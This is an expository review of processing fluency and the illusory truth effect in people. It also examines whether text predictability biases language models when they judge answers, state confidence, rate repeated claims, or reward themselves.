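# Processing Fluency as a Misleading Truth Cue in Model Self-Evaluation

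## What fluency means in people and in language models

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person processes or retrieves something, and people use that ease when they make judgments. They tend to believe statements that read smoothly and trust answers that come to mind at once. They also find a claim more credible merely because they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Language models now make similar judgments when developers have them grade answers, state how sure they are, and learn from their own verdicts. Nobody has shown that a model feels ease, but some text is far more predictable to a model than other text, and researchers have asked whether predictability affects a model's judgments much as ease affects people's.

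*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) reports this kind of error in a reading test given to five language models. The model receives a story or magazine article of about 4,200 words, a multiple-choice question about it, and two answers, each with a short explanation. The model itself wrote the wrong answer earlier, and a different model wrote the right one. The larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy fell steeply when the wrong answer was their own. When an outside model replaced two words in the wrong answer's explanation with synonyms, the judges chose the right answer more often.

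Mahbub and Feng think the judge partly recognises its own style and favours it. Perhaps the judge instead favours whatever text it predicts easily, whoever wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that a model's own phrasing is usually the phrasing it would have predicted. Substituting a synonym makes that phrasing less predictable. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of predictability and a clear idea of what it would mean for predictability to mislead.

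### Ease in people

Psychologists distinguish kinds of fluency by which mental process is easy. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, describes perceptual fluency as the ease of identifying a stimulus's physical form, which depends on factors like print contrast or the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Conceptual fluency is the ease of understanding meaning, which is greater when a message is simple and fits its context and what the reader already knows. Retrieval fluency is the ease of recalling something from memory. Some psychologists use the term answer fluency when the thing recalled is the answer to a problem, and *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) argues that answer fluency affects later reasoning differently from the ease of reading the problem.

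People notice ease much better than they notice where it comes from. In Schwarz's example, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font expect the exercises to be demanding, because they mistake the difficulty of reading for the difficulty of the exercises. People can misjudge truth in the same way. A sentence may read easily because it fits what the reader knows or because the reader saw it yesterday, and the two kinds of ease feel much alike.

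One way of producing conceptual fluency is close to what language models do. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) describe experiments that vary how strongly a sentence leads the reader to expect its last word. The same word, "trail", is easier to process at the end of a sentence about hikers getting lost than at the end of one about helping a company build something, where it is less predictable.

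### Predictability in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It generates text by picking a token from that distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. To score existing text, a researcher feeds it to the model and records the probability the model gave each token based on the ones before it.

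The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of that number, and the log-probability of a text is the sum over its tokens. Since every extra token lowers the sum, researchers usually divide by the number of tokens, L:

mean log-probability = (1/L) × Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity turns this average into a measure of surprise:

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short answer the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −0.69, which average −0.92, so the answer's perplexity is exp(0.92), or about 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean it had given every token a probability of 1.

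Because perplexity averages over tokens, a false sentence can have a lower perplexity than a true one. In a false sentence of 20 tokens with ordinary wording, a model might give 19 tokens a probability of 0.8 and the one that makes the sentence false, perhaps a wrong date, a probability of 0.01. The perplexity is only about 1.6. A true sentence in odd wording, with every token at 0.4, has a perplexity of 2.5. The model gave the wrong date a low probability, but the average mostly reflects the wording around it.

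Perplexity also depends on the model and the context. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges from four model families predicted the first 400 characters of various answers. The mean log-probability was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. An answer is easier to predict once the model has seen the question, so scoring it without the question gives a different measure. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore had the judge answer the question first, then replaced the judge's answer with each candidate answer and measured the candidate's perplexity there.

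### Verdicts, stated confidence and self-reward

In this field, a judge is a language model that grades answers or chooses between them. Researchers often also record the probability the judge assigns to each possible verdict, because that probability can change substantially, for example from 55% to 90% in favour of an answer, without changing the judge's choice.

Verbal confidence is a model's statement, as a number or a phrase, of how sure it is of an answer. It differs from log-probability because the model generates the statement as text, and can write "95% sure" after an answer whose tokens it gave low probabilities.

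Self-reward is a training signal that a model produces by judging its own output or by measuring its own certainty. In the first form, the model writes several answers and grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. In the second, training rewards confident predictions without any grading, so predictability is nearly the reward itself. A biased self-reward can affect more than the single comparison that a biased evaluation would spoil, because it changes the model that will produce the next verdict.

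Calibration and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measure two separate qualities of confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for people, between metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity.

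Suppose a model gives five answers. Three are right, with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two are wrong, with confidence of 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Average confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%, so the model is somewhat overconfident.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A second model reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and 80% of its answers are correct. Its average confidence is 88%, which is too high, but its AUROC is 1. This difference matters for studying fluency.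 A model's AUROC would not suffer if it were equally overconfident about everything. It would fall if the model were overconfident mainly about wrong answers in familiar wording, because those answers would then get higher confidence than right ones.

### When a cue misleads

Fluency misleads when people or models rate a more fluent text higher even though its correctness and the other legitimate evidence are unchanged. Which evidence is legitimate depends on the task. A judge can consider smooth wording when choosing the clearer of two essays, but not when deciding which of two dates is right. Fluency here means how easily a person processes the text or how predictable the text is to a model.

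A correlation between predictability and favourable judgments does not meet the test, because true and well-written text is often more predictable. Cacioli measured confidence by the mean log-probability of a model's answer, for four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. Accuracy rose from each quarter of the log-probability range to the next in all eight combinations of model and question set. On TriviaQA, one of the two sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. A judge that preferred predictable answers there would often prefer correct ones.

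Reber and Unkelbach make a similar defence of people who trust ease. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent statement is true is

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) P(true) / [P(fluent | true) P(true) + P(fluent | false) P(false)]

They consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that meeting them makes true and false statements equally fluent. The fraction then reduces to P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has met. If that share is 90%, and the person accepts 60% of fluent statements (roughly the rate in one experiment with 71 students), then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the judgments are correct. They conclude that trusting fluency beats chance when more than half of the statements a person has met are true.

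This defence is modest, because under their assumption fluency doesn't help people tell true from false among statements they have already met. But it does explain why relying on fluency looks so bad in laboratory results. Experimenters typically make repeated statements no more likely to be true than new ones, which removes whatever value the cue has outside the laboratory, and then count reliance on it as error. The test above works the same way. A judge that fails it relies on predictability, but how much this reduces its accuracy in ordinary use depends on how often predictable statements are false or unpredictable ones true.

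Statistical controls provide some evidence that predictability influences judges. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own model family, and that the coefficient for shared family fell from 0.299 to 0.116 when predictability was added to the regression. They do not conclude that predictability caused the higher ratings, because something else could make the same text both easier to predict and more highly rated. They write that a direct test would vary predictability while holding quality fixed. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges favoured low-perplexity text more than human raters did, but this comparison has a related weakness, because human raters can also be wrong.

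Even when the correct answer is known, a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because a model probably judges badly on questions it could not answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore repeated several earlier experiments, including the reading test described above, with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning, which was 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a lower chance than it gave other models'.

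The synonym experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because Mahbub and Feng changed the wording and left the chosen option alone. Human raters who compared 500 of the original and altered texts found them equal in quality. The judges also reacted more strongly to the synonyms when the altered answer was their own than when it came from another model. Mahbub and Feng take this as a sign of self-recognition, but a judge that simply favoured predictable text would show the same pattern. They borrowed the small word changes from methods for detecting machine-written text, which work because such changes disturb perplexity most for the model that wrote the text. Wording therefore affected the verdicts while correctness stayed fixed, but it remains unclear whether the judges were responding to authorship or to predictability.

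### Where the analogy stops

Low perplexity does not mean that a model processes the text faster or has a feeling of ease. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes every token through the same stack of layers. The computation for a token grows with the length of the text before it but does not depend on how predictable the token is. A judge model reading an answer in its prompt therefore does the same amount of work on 100 tokens of cliché as on 100 tokens of nonsense, whereas a person would slow down on the nonsense and notice the change.

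Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can use more tokens on a harder problem, which is at least a kind of effort. But the number of tokens is separate from how predictable they are, and a long chain of reasoning may consist of very predictable sentences.

Some kinds of human fluency have closer counterparts in language models than others. The closest is for conceptual fluency, which resembles the predictability of words in context. A possible counterpart to retrieval fluency is the probability that a model gives to its own answer as it writes it. Cacioli measured this probability and called it "a fluency measure", but denied that it is a purely metacognitive signal in any cognitive sense. Perceptual fluency has hardly any counterpart in a model that receives text as tokens, since a faint or ugly font does not change the tokens.

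## Human experiments on ease, truth and confidence

### Repetition and belief

The experimental study of repetition and belief began with Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. Participants came to three sessions, two weeks apart, and each time judged 60 statements on a scale from certainly false to certainly true. The subjects included politics, sports and the arts, and the claims were plausible but too obscure for most college students to know. One false statement was that only technically advanced societies have divorce. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

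*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies of this kind and distinguished two measures of the effect. The within-items measure is the rise in a statement's rating between the first and second encounter. The between-items measure is the difference in ratings between repeated and new statements in the final session. The average effect was about d = 0.39 within items and 0.50 between items, where d is the difference between two mean ratings divided by their standard deviation.

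A newer meta-analysis with a larger sample gives a somewhat lower estimate. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak results went unpublished. After correction for this, the average effect was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44; g is nearly the same measure as d). If ratings follow a normal distribution, an effect of that size means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement is higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements, but it was smaller for news headlines than for trivia statements.

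The average effect was 0.42 when participants did something irrelevant at the first encounter, such as rating how interesting each statement was, but only 0.10 when they judged its truth. This may partly explain why Dechêne and colleagues found smaller effects within items, since a within-items comparison requires a truth rating at the first encounter. Hasher and colleagues also collected truth ratings every time and still found an effect, but their sessions were two weeks apart, and Ye and colleagues report that the protection that an early truth judgment provides seems to wear off after about two days.

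### Ease without repetition

Repetition makes a claim easier to process, but it also leaves a memory of having met the claim before, which a person might reasonably take as a sign that it has some support. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, therefore varied ease alone. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half of the statements named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. The text appeared on a white background, in either blue or red, which were easy to read, or green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Participants accepted the harder-to-read statements at chance level and the easier ones significantly more often than chance. The effect was small, at about d = 0.13, or roughly a third of Ye and colleagues' estimate for repetition.

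Wording can have a similar influence. In *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh cite an experiment in which people found "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more apt than the same saying ending in "unmasks". The two versions make the same claim, but the rhyme may also give pleasure or suggest an old proverb. Changing the text's colour is a cleaner test because the wording stays the same.

In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied colour contrast in two online studies to test whether ease of reading alone makes statements seem truer. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so contrast did affect ease of reading, but they did not judge those statements any truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought. It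 is well established that repetition makes statements seem truer, but the evidence that ease alone can produce this effect is weaker than it was a few years ago.

### Felt ease, recognition and linked memories

The classic explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that repetition makes them easier to process, and people take this feeling of ease as a sign of truth. People may instead recognise the statement and treat the second encounter as confirmation. Reber and Unkelbach review evidence for both explanations. In one study with a long delay, participants gave higher truth ratings to statements they recognised, but other studies found that repeated statements gained credibility even when participants did not recognise them. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl (2009) also attribute the effect to both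 a controlled process based on recollection and an automatic one based on ease.

Recognition and ease can also have opposite effects on whether people judge a claim true. In a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues, participants learned that every statement from a male source was true and every statement from a female source false, or the reverse. They later judged statements from the false source to be true more often than new statements. Begg and colleagues concluded that participants had forgotten the source and were relying on ease. However, that result is not typical. Across 16 effect sizes in the analysis by Ye and colleagues, statements from a source that participants knew to be unreliable were less believable than new ones (g = −0.73). Remembering where a claim came from can evidently outweigh the effect of ease.

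Unkelbach and Rom's 2017 referential theory explains the effect without relying on a feeling. A statement about crocodiles and sleep activates what a person already remembers about both, and reading it strengthens the links between those memories. When the statement is repeated, it fits a more coherent set of memories, so the person accepts it. On this theory, reading a statement should not make a later one that contradicts it seem truer. But Brashier and Marsh cite a case in which people read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open, and a week later the claim that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed seemed truer to them than new statements did. This result is easier to explain if the key concepts had become easier to process.

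Response times suggest that repetition acts at more than one point in a judgment. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* uses a diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for a response. Repetition shortened reading times and biased people towards answering "true". It also seemed to make evidence for "true" build up faster, but only when the analysis included reading time as well as answering time.

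### Ease relative to expectation

People seem to respond less to how easy something is than to whether it is easier than they expected. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams (1998) that used ordinary words, invented words that are easy to read, like HENSION, and invented words that are hard to read, like STOFWUS. Participants read a set of these and then saw a mixture of old and new items. They pronounced each item, decided whether it was a real word, and said whether it had been in the first set.

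Easy invented words, such as HENSION, attracted the most false claims of having been seen before, even though participants processed real words more easily. If ease alone created a sense of familiarity, new real words would have attracted the most. People expect real words to read easily, so they don't look for a reason when it happens. HENSION looks like nonsense but reads smoothly, and the reader attributes the unexpected smoothness to an earlier encounter. A reader judging truth could attribute unexpected ease to truth in the same way.

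According to Brashier and Marsh, the illusory truth effect is largest when people judge repeated and new statements in one list, where the repeated ones stand out as easier. This is so even though a mixed list also gives people the best chance to notice the repetition. Ye and colleagues found a smaller average effect when separate groups judged repeated and new statements (0.17) than when the same people judged both (0.38), but only five effect sizes came from separate groups, too few to establish a difference.

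The most direct test of relative ease in truth judgments used colour contrast. In 2008 Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found that an easy-to-read statement seemed especially true after a run of harder ones. Aktepe and Heck tried to reproduce this result, but in their studies the unexpected switch to an easier statement made no difference. The evidence that relative ease matters is therefore stronger for judgments of familiarity than for judgments of truth.

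### When people know better

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief in statements even when participants probably knew the answer. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition affects belief only when people don't know the answer. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes the design of the 2015 paper's second experiment and reanalyses data from 39 participants in it. Participants judged 176 statements, half true and half false, and had seen half of the statements in an earlier phase. According to general-knowledge norms, people were likely to know half of the facts involved, such as that the Pacific is the largest ocean, and unlikely to know the rest, such as Billy the Kid's surname.

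Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of how people reach a verdict. In both, a person retrieves the relevant knowledge with probability K and answers correctly, relies on ease with probability F and answers "true", or guesses "true" with probability G. In the knowledge-first model, people use ease only when they fail to retrieve the knowledge. In the ease-first model, they search for knowledge only when they are not relying on ease. The probability of calling a false statement true is

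knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

For true statements the two models make the same prediction, because knowledge and ease both lead to the answer "true". The table shows an invented case in which K is 0.6, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Model | True statements called true, new and repeated | False statements called true, new and repeated | Gap between true and false, new and repeated |
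|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 82%, 86% | 22%, 26% | 60 points, 60 points |
| Ease first | 82%, 86% | 28%, 44% | 54 points, 42 points |

If people consult their knowledge first, repetition makes them say "true" more often without changing how well they tell true statements from false ones. If they rely on ease first, repetition also makes them worse at telling the two apart. Fazio and colleagues found that only the ease-first model fitted their data.

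Two recent papers make that conclusion less certain. In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, Shechter and Klauer (2025) object that Fazio and colleagues assumed the same K for true and false statements. A true statement closely matches the memory that confirms it, whereas a false one is a poorer reminder of the fact that contradicts it. When they let K be lower for false statements, the two models did about equally well on seven earlier data sets. They also note that Fazio and colleagues classed a false statement as known even if only 60% of people in the norming study had responded to it correctly.

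Because the models' predictions differ only for false statements, Shechter and Klauer ran an experiment that included implausible falsehoods. Their 198 participants rated 60 statements for interest and then judged the truth of 120, half of which they had just seen. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements (d = 0.37), followed by plausible falsehoods (0.25) and implausible falsehoods (0.17). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model fitted them badly.

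A second experiment, with 126 students, varied how easily people could retrieve what they knew. For example, a student might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, then judge the statement that a glider is an airplane without an engine, or a false version that said the same of a helicopter. Such hints made the students much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again did better, though this time the data departed significantly from its predictions too.

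Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, ran three experiments that varied the proportion of true statements. The results mostly pointed to a loss of accuracy, as the ease-first model predicts, but they could not reject the knowledge-first model when K could differ between true and false statements. They add that F may measure recognition or coherent memories as well as ease. It is still unclear whether repetition makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood or only more willing to say "true", but knowledge clearly does not remove the effect of repetition.

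### Confidence in answers

Kelley and Lindsay (1993), in *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing*, had people produce answers themselves, whereas the experimenter supplied the claim in the experiments so far. Participants first read a list of words that included answers to some of the general-knowledge questions they would be asked later, some right and others wrong but related to the right one. Before a question about Buffalo Bill's surname, for instance, someone might read "Cody", which is correct, or "Hickok", the surname of another figure of the American West. Reading an answer beforehand made participants more likely to give it, and they gave it faster and with more confidence, whether it was right or wrong.

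Reading "Hickok" on a list is not evidence about Buffalo Bill, so the added confidence was unwarranted, and it would lower AUROC if it occurred mainly on wrong answers. Repetition has a similar effect. *The illusory certainty* reports that people are more confident in their truth judgments about repeated information, whether or not it is true.

The psychologist Asher Koriat's general explanation of such results is that people cannot check directly whether an answer is correct, so they infer their confidence from cues, such as how quickly the answer came and how much of what they remember supports it. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat proposes that a person choosing between two answers draws a small sample of considerations from memory. The person picks the answer that most of these considerations support, and is more confident the more the considerations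 agree.

Suppose someone is deciding whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and draws three considerations, each with a 70% chance of favouring Sydney. All three considerations agree for 44% of the people who choose Sydney, but for only 12.5% of those who choose Canberra. People who give the wrong answer will therefore usually be more confident than people who give the right one, because most of what comes to mind about Australian cities favours Sydney.

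Koriat reported in 2008 that confidence followed the popularity of an answer. On questions that most people got wrong, the wrong answers came with more confidence than the right ones, so the AUROC of confidence would be below 0.5. On most general-knowledge questions, the popular answer is correct, so the same cues make confidence a fairly good guide to accuracy.

### Why people trust ease

The lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik separates the quality of a cue from how much people use it. People often have to judge something they cannot observe, such as how many deaths stomach cancer causes, by means of cues they can observe. One correlation, the cue's validity, connects the cue with the fact. Another connects the cue with people's judgments. If the rest of what shapes the judgments is unrelated to the fact, accuracy is the product of the two:

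r(judgment, fact) = r(cue, fact) × r(cue, judgment)

For example, if ease has a correlation of 0.3 with truth and 0.5 with judgments of truth, the judgments have a correlation of 0.15 with truth. In the usual laboratory design, ease is uncorrelated with truth, so relying on it does not make people's judgments more accurate.

Reber and Unkelbach defended relying on ease by assuming only that most statements people encounter are true. Brashier and Marsh add a reason to think ease can also help people choose between a true statement and false alternatives. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people hear the true version more often than any single false one. For example, if a person hears 100 claims about the capital of Argentina, and 40 name Buenos Aires while the other 60 name 12 different cities five times each, most of the claims are false, but the person has still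 heard Buenos Aires eight times as often as any other city.

This argument fails when many people make the same error. Many people believe that a camel's hump stores water, and they may well have heard this more often than the truth, that it stores fat. The argument also barely applies to new statements that merely resemble familiar ones. Reber and Unkelbach point out that people process items more easily when those items share the structure of earlier ones, and that structural similarity to true statements is a poor guarantee of truth. They knew of little research on whether this similarity affects judgments of truth.

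If people trust ease because easy statements have usually been true, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach (2007) tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. Participants first judged simple statements, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. For one group, all the true statements appeared in high-contrast text, which is easier to read, and all the false ones in low-contrast text. For another group, the contrasts were reversed. When both groups then judged obscure statements, the first tended to believe the high-contrast ones and the second the low-contrast ones. In a further experiment, people who had learned from contrast that ease meant falsehood also became less inclined to believe repeated statements. Later experiments did not find this transfer from contrast to repetition, so the learned rule may apply only to the kind of ease people learned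 it from.

Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, noted that Unkelbach's training statements were so easy that participants could have answered from knowledge. They instead used obscure statements, all true, and gave feedback designed to make contrast seem either a reliable sign of truth or irrelevant. Across five experiments, participants relied on contrast more when it had led them to correct answers before. People can evidently learn to use contrast as a cue, but Aktepe and Heck's results make it doubtful that they use it without such training.

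Without feedback, people seem to adjust very little. Ye and colleagues found that the illusory truth effect was about as large in experiments with mostly false statements as in experiments with mostly true ones. However, Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which participants who thought that most familiar statements were false treated familiarity as a sign of falsehood. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repeated information can also seem more fake, which suggests that people read ease as support for whatever property they are asked about.

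### What helps people resist it

General warnings seem to do little to reduce the illusory truth effect. In studies that told participants at the first encounter that some statements might be false, Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34, compared with 0.44 in studies without such a warning. The difference was not significant after they controlled for other features of the studies. A warning just before the final judgment made no detectable difference. Warnings have sometimes worked better in single experiments. Brashier and Marsh mention one, unpublished when they wrote, in which leaving out the usual warning doubled the effect. They also cite research in which people failed to discount ease even after reading an explanation of the effect.

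People readily discount ease in tasks other than judging truth. For example, they normally judge how assertive they are by how easily they can recall examples of being assertive. Scholl and colleagues describe an experiment in which this effect disappeared when people could blame the ease or difficulty on something unrelated. People may find ease harder to discount when judging truth because the two often do go together, which gives them less reason to dismiss it.

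Asking people to judge truth when they first see a claim reduces the illusion much more than a warning does, probably because it prompts them to retrieve what they know before the claim becomes familiar. The benefit is short-lived, as the two-day limit shows. Specific information about a statement can help even more. When participants learned after the first phase which statements were false, they later judged those statements less true than new ones, with an average effect of −1.12, though this rests on only seven effect sizes. Brief labels marking statements as false or disputed had no reliable effect on average (0.04, from five effect sizes). Paying people to be accurate does not remove the illusion.

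A more indirect remedy was to make text harder to read, in the hope that people would think again. In *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 Princeton students three short problems that invite a quick wrong answer. Of those who read the problems in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a faint, small one. The finding became well known, but in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the share of problems solved.

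*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* reports experiments in which an answer that came to mind quickly felt more right, and people spent less time reconsidering it. A hard-to-read font changed neither how right the first answer felt nor how often people were correct.

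## Repeated and familiar claims put to language models

A claim can be familiar to a language model either because it appeared earlier in the prompt or because it appeared in the model's training text. Researchers can easily control repetition in a prompt, so experiments on it closely follow those done with people. Familiarity from training is harder to study because developers seldom publish their training text, so researchers usually have to estimate it from how predictable the claim is to the model.

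### From people to GPT-3

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, gave the same task to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a separate run of text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers wrote 100 new statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant first rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful), using one six-point scale per statement. The participant then rated 32 statements, half of them repeated from the first round, sometimes on the same scale and sometimes on a different one.

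Unlike people, the model kept no memory between requests, so Griffin and colleagues began the second prompt with a list of its first-round ratings, such as that it had found a statement about frogs quite uninteresting. They also considered training the model further on the statements, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school.

Rating a statement on another scale raised its later truth rating. For a statement that would otherwise be rated at the middle of the truth scale, the rise was 0.54 points in the model (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.95) and 0.26 points in people (0.12 to 0.39). The interest, importance and sentiment scales were controls, since those ratings would also have risen if repetition simply raised every rating. None of them changed significantly in either group.

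The truth ratings did not change when participants had already rated the same statement for truth. In people, this agrees with other evidence that an early truth judgment protects against the effect of repetition. The model, however, could have simply copied its earlier truth rating, which was included in the second prompt.

The model's reactions also varied much more from statement to statement than people's did, and some of its ratings were strange to begin with. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest truth rating, while people's ratings averaged 2 out of 6. Griffin and colleagues warned that a different list of statements might have produced different results.

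### Four newer models and a simulated news feed

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, used the same 100 statements to test whether the effect held in newer models. They told each model to act as a user of the social network X and showed it five news feeds of four tweets each. One statement appeared as a tweet in all five feeds, and 15 others appeared once each. The model chose whether to reshare each tweet, comment on it or ignore it. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the repeated statement and three it had not seen on a scale from 1 to 7.

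The four models, Gemma-3-4b, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5-nano, were all small. Each statement was the repeated tweet in ten different sets of feeds, and the researchers ran every set three times for each of the four rating scales. They tested the three open models at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. GPT-5-nano could run at only one temperature, so there were seven combinations of model and temperature, with 336,000 ratings in all.

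Bouleimen and colleagues described the effect of repetition with a formula adapted from Griffin and colleagues:

repeated rating = unseen rating + offset + tilt × (unseen rating − 4)

The unseen rating is a statement's average rating when it was new to the conversation. The offset is the predicted change for a statement with an unseen rating of 4, which means "uncertain" on the truth scale. The tilt is how the change depends on the unseen rating. If it is negative, statements that looked false gain more than statements that looked true. The table gives the values for truth ratings at the higher temperature and what they imply for two claims, one that a model rates 2 ("probably false") when new and one that it rates 6 ("probably true").

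| Model | Offset | Tilt | Claim at 2 moves to | Claim at 6 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | −0.23 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.87 | −0.37 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | −0.15 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.06 | 0.00 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Both values for GPT-5-nano are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma, repetition moves a claim rated "probably false" most of the way to "uncertain" but hardly changes one that already looked true, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to about 2.5. The limited room for ratings to rise near the top of the scale does not fully explain this, since leaving out statements rated above 6 when unseen barely changed the estimates.

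Bouleimen and colleagues compared the four scales by fitting a second statistical model to all the individual ratings. The model estimates how much higher, on average, repeated statements scored than unseen ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
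| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Gemma's ratings of repeated tweets rose on every scale, but most on truth, which Bouleimen and colleagues count as an illusory truth effect. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more. Bouleimen and colleagues classify this as mere exposure, psychologist Robert Zajonc's term for people's tendency to come to like things they have encountered before. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, and it rated repeated tweets as less interesting. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, but its ratings on the other three scales fell, which fits neither description.

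A rise on every scale does not count as an illusory truth effect because it is not evidence that the model is judging truth differently. A model that tended to give repeated items higher numbers, whatever the question, would produce the same pattern. But Qwen's result does not rule out something like fluency. Human experiments suggest that people treat ease of processing as support for whatever property they are judging, and a model that did the same would also raise all its ratings. Whatever the cause, Qwen's truth ratings rose by a full point, which matters to anyone using it to check facts.

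The averages also make the case for Gemma look clearer than it is. For a statement it rated 4 when unseen, the predicted rise was almost the same for truth (0.87) as for importance (0.88). The average rise was smaller for importance because unseen statements started higher on that scale (about 4.5, compared with 3.8 for truth), and Gemma's importance ratings rose much less for statements that started high. A list of statements that looked truer and less important might have made Gemma resemble Qwen. Repetition did not raise Gemma's truth ratings for the ten statements that were really opinions, such as "Money can buy happiness".

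The results are less precise than the number of ratings suggests. Bouleimen and colleagues report that the three runs of each set of feeds gave practically identical ratings, even at the higher temperature, so the extra runs added little independent evidence. This hardly matters for Gemma and Qwen, whose truth ratings moved by about a point, but it matters more for Llama, whose ratings rose by only a tenth of a point on average. Differences between the surrounding feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, whereas repetition, the rating scale and the choice of model together explained 6.4%.

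### Repetition as evidence or instruction

A claim that appears in five feeds in a row may have some support, since many people might have posted it. The models had no information showing that the experimenters had deliberately chosen and repeated the tweet. Griffin and colleagues' design is less open to this objection, because a request to rate a claim's interest gives no evidence that the claim is true.

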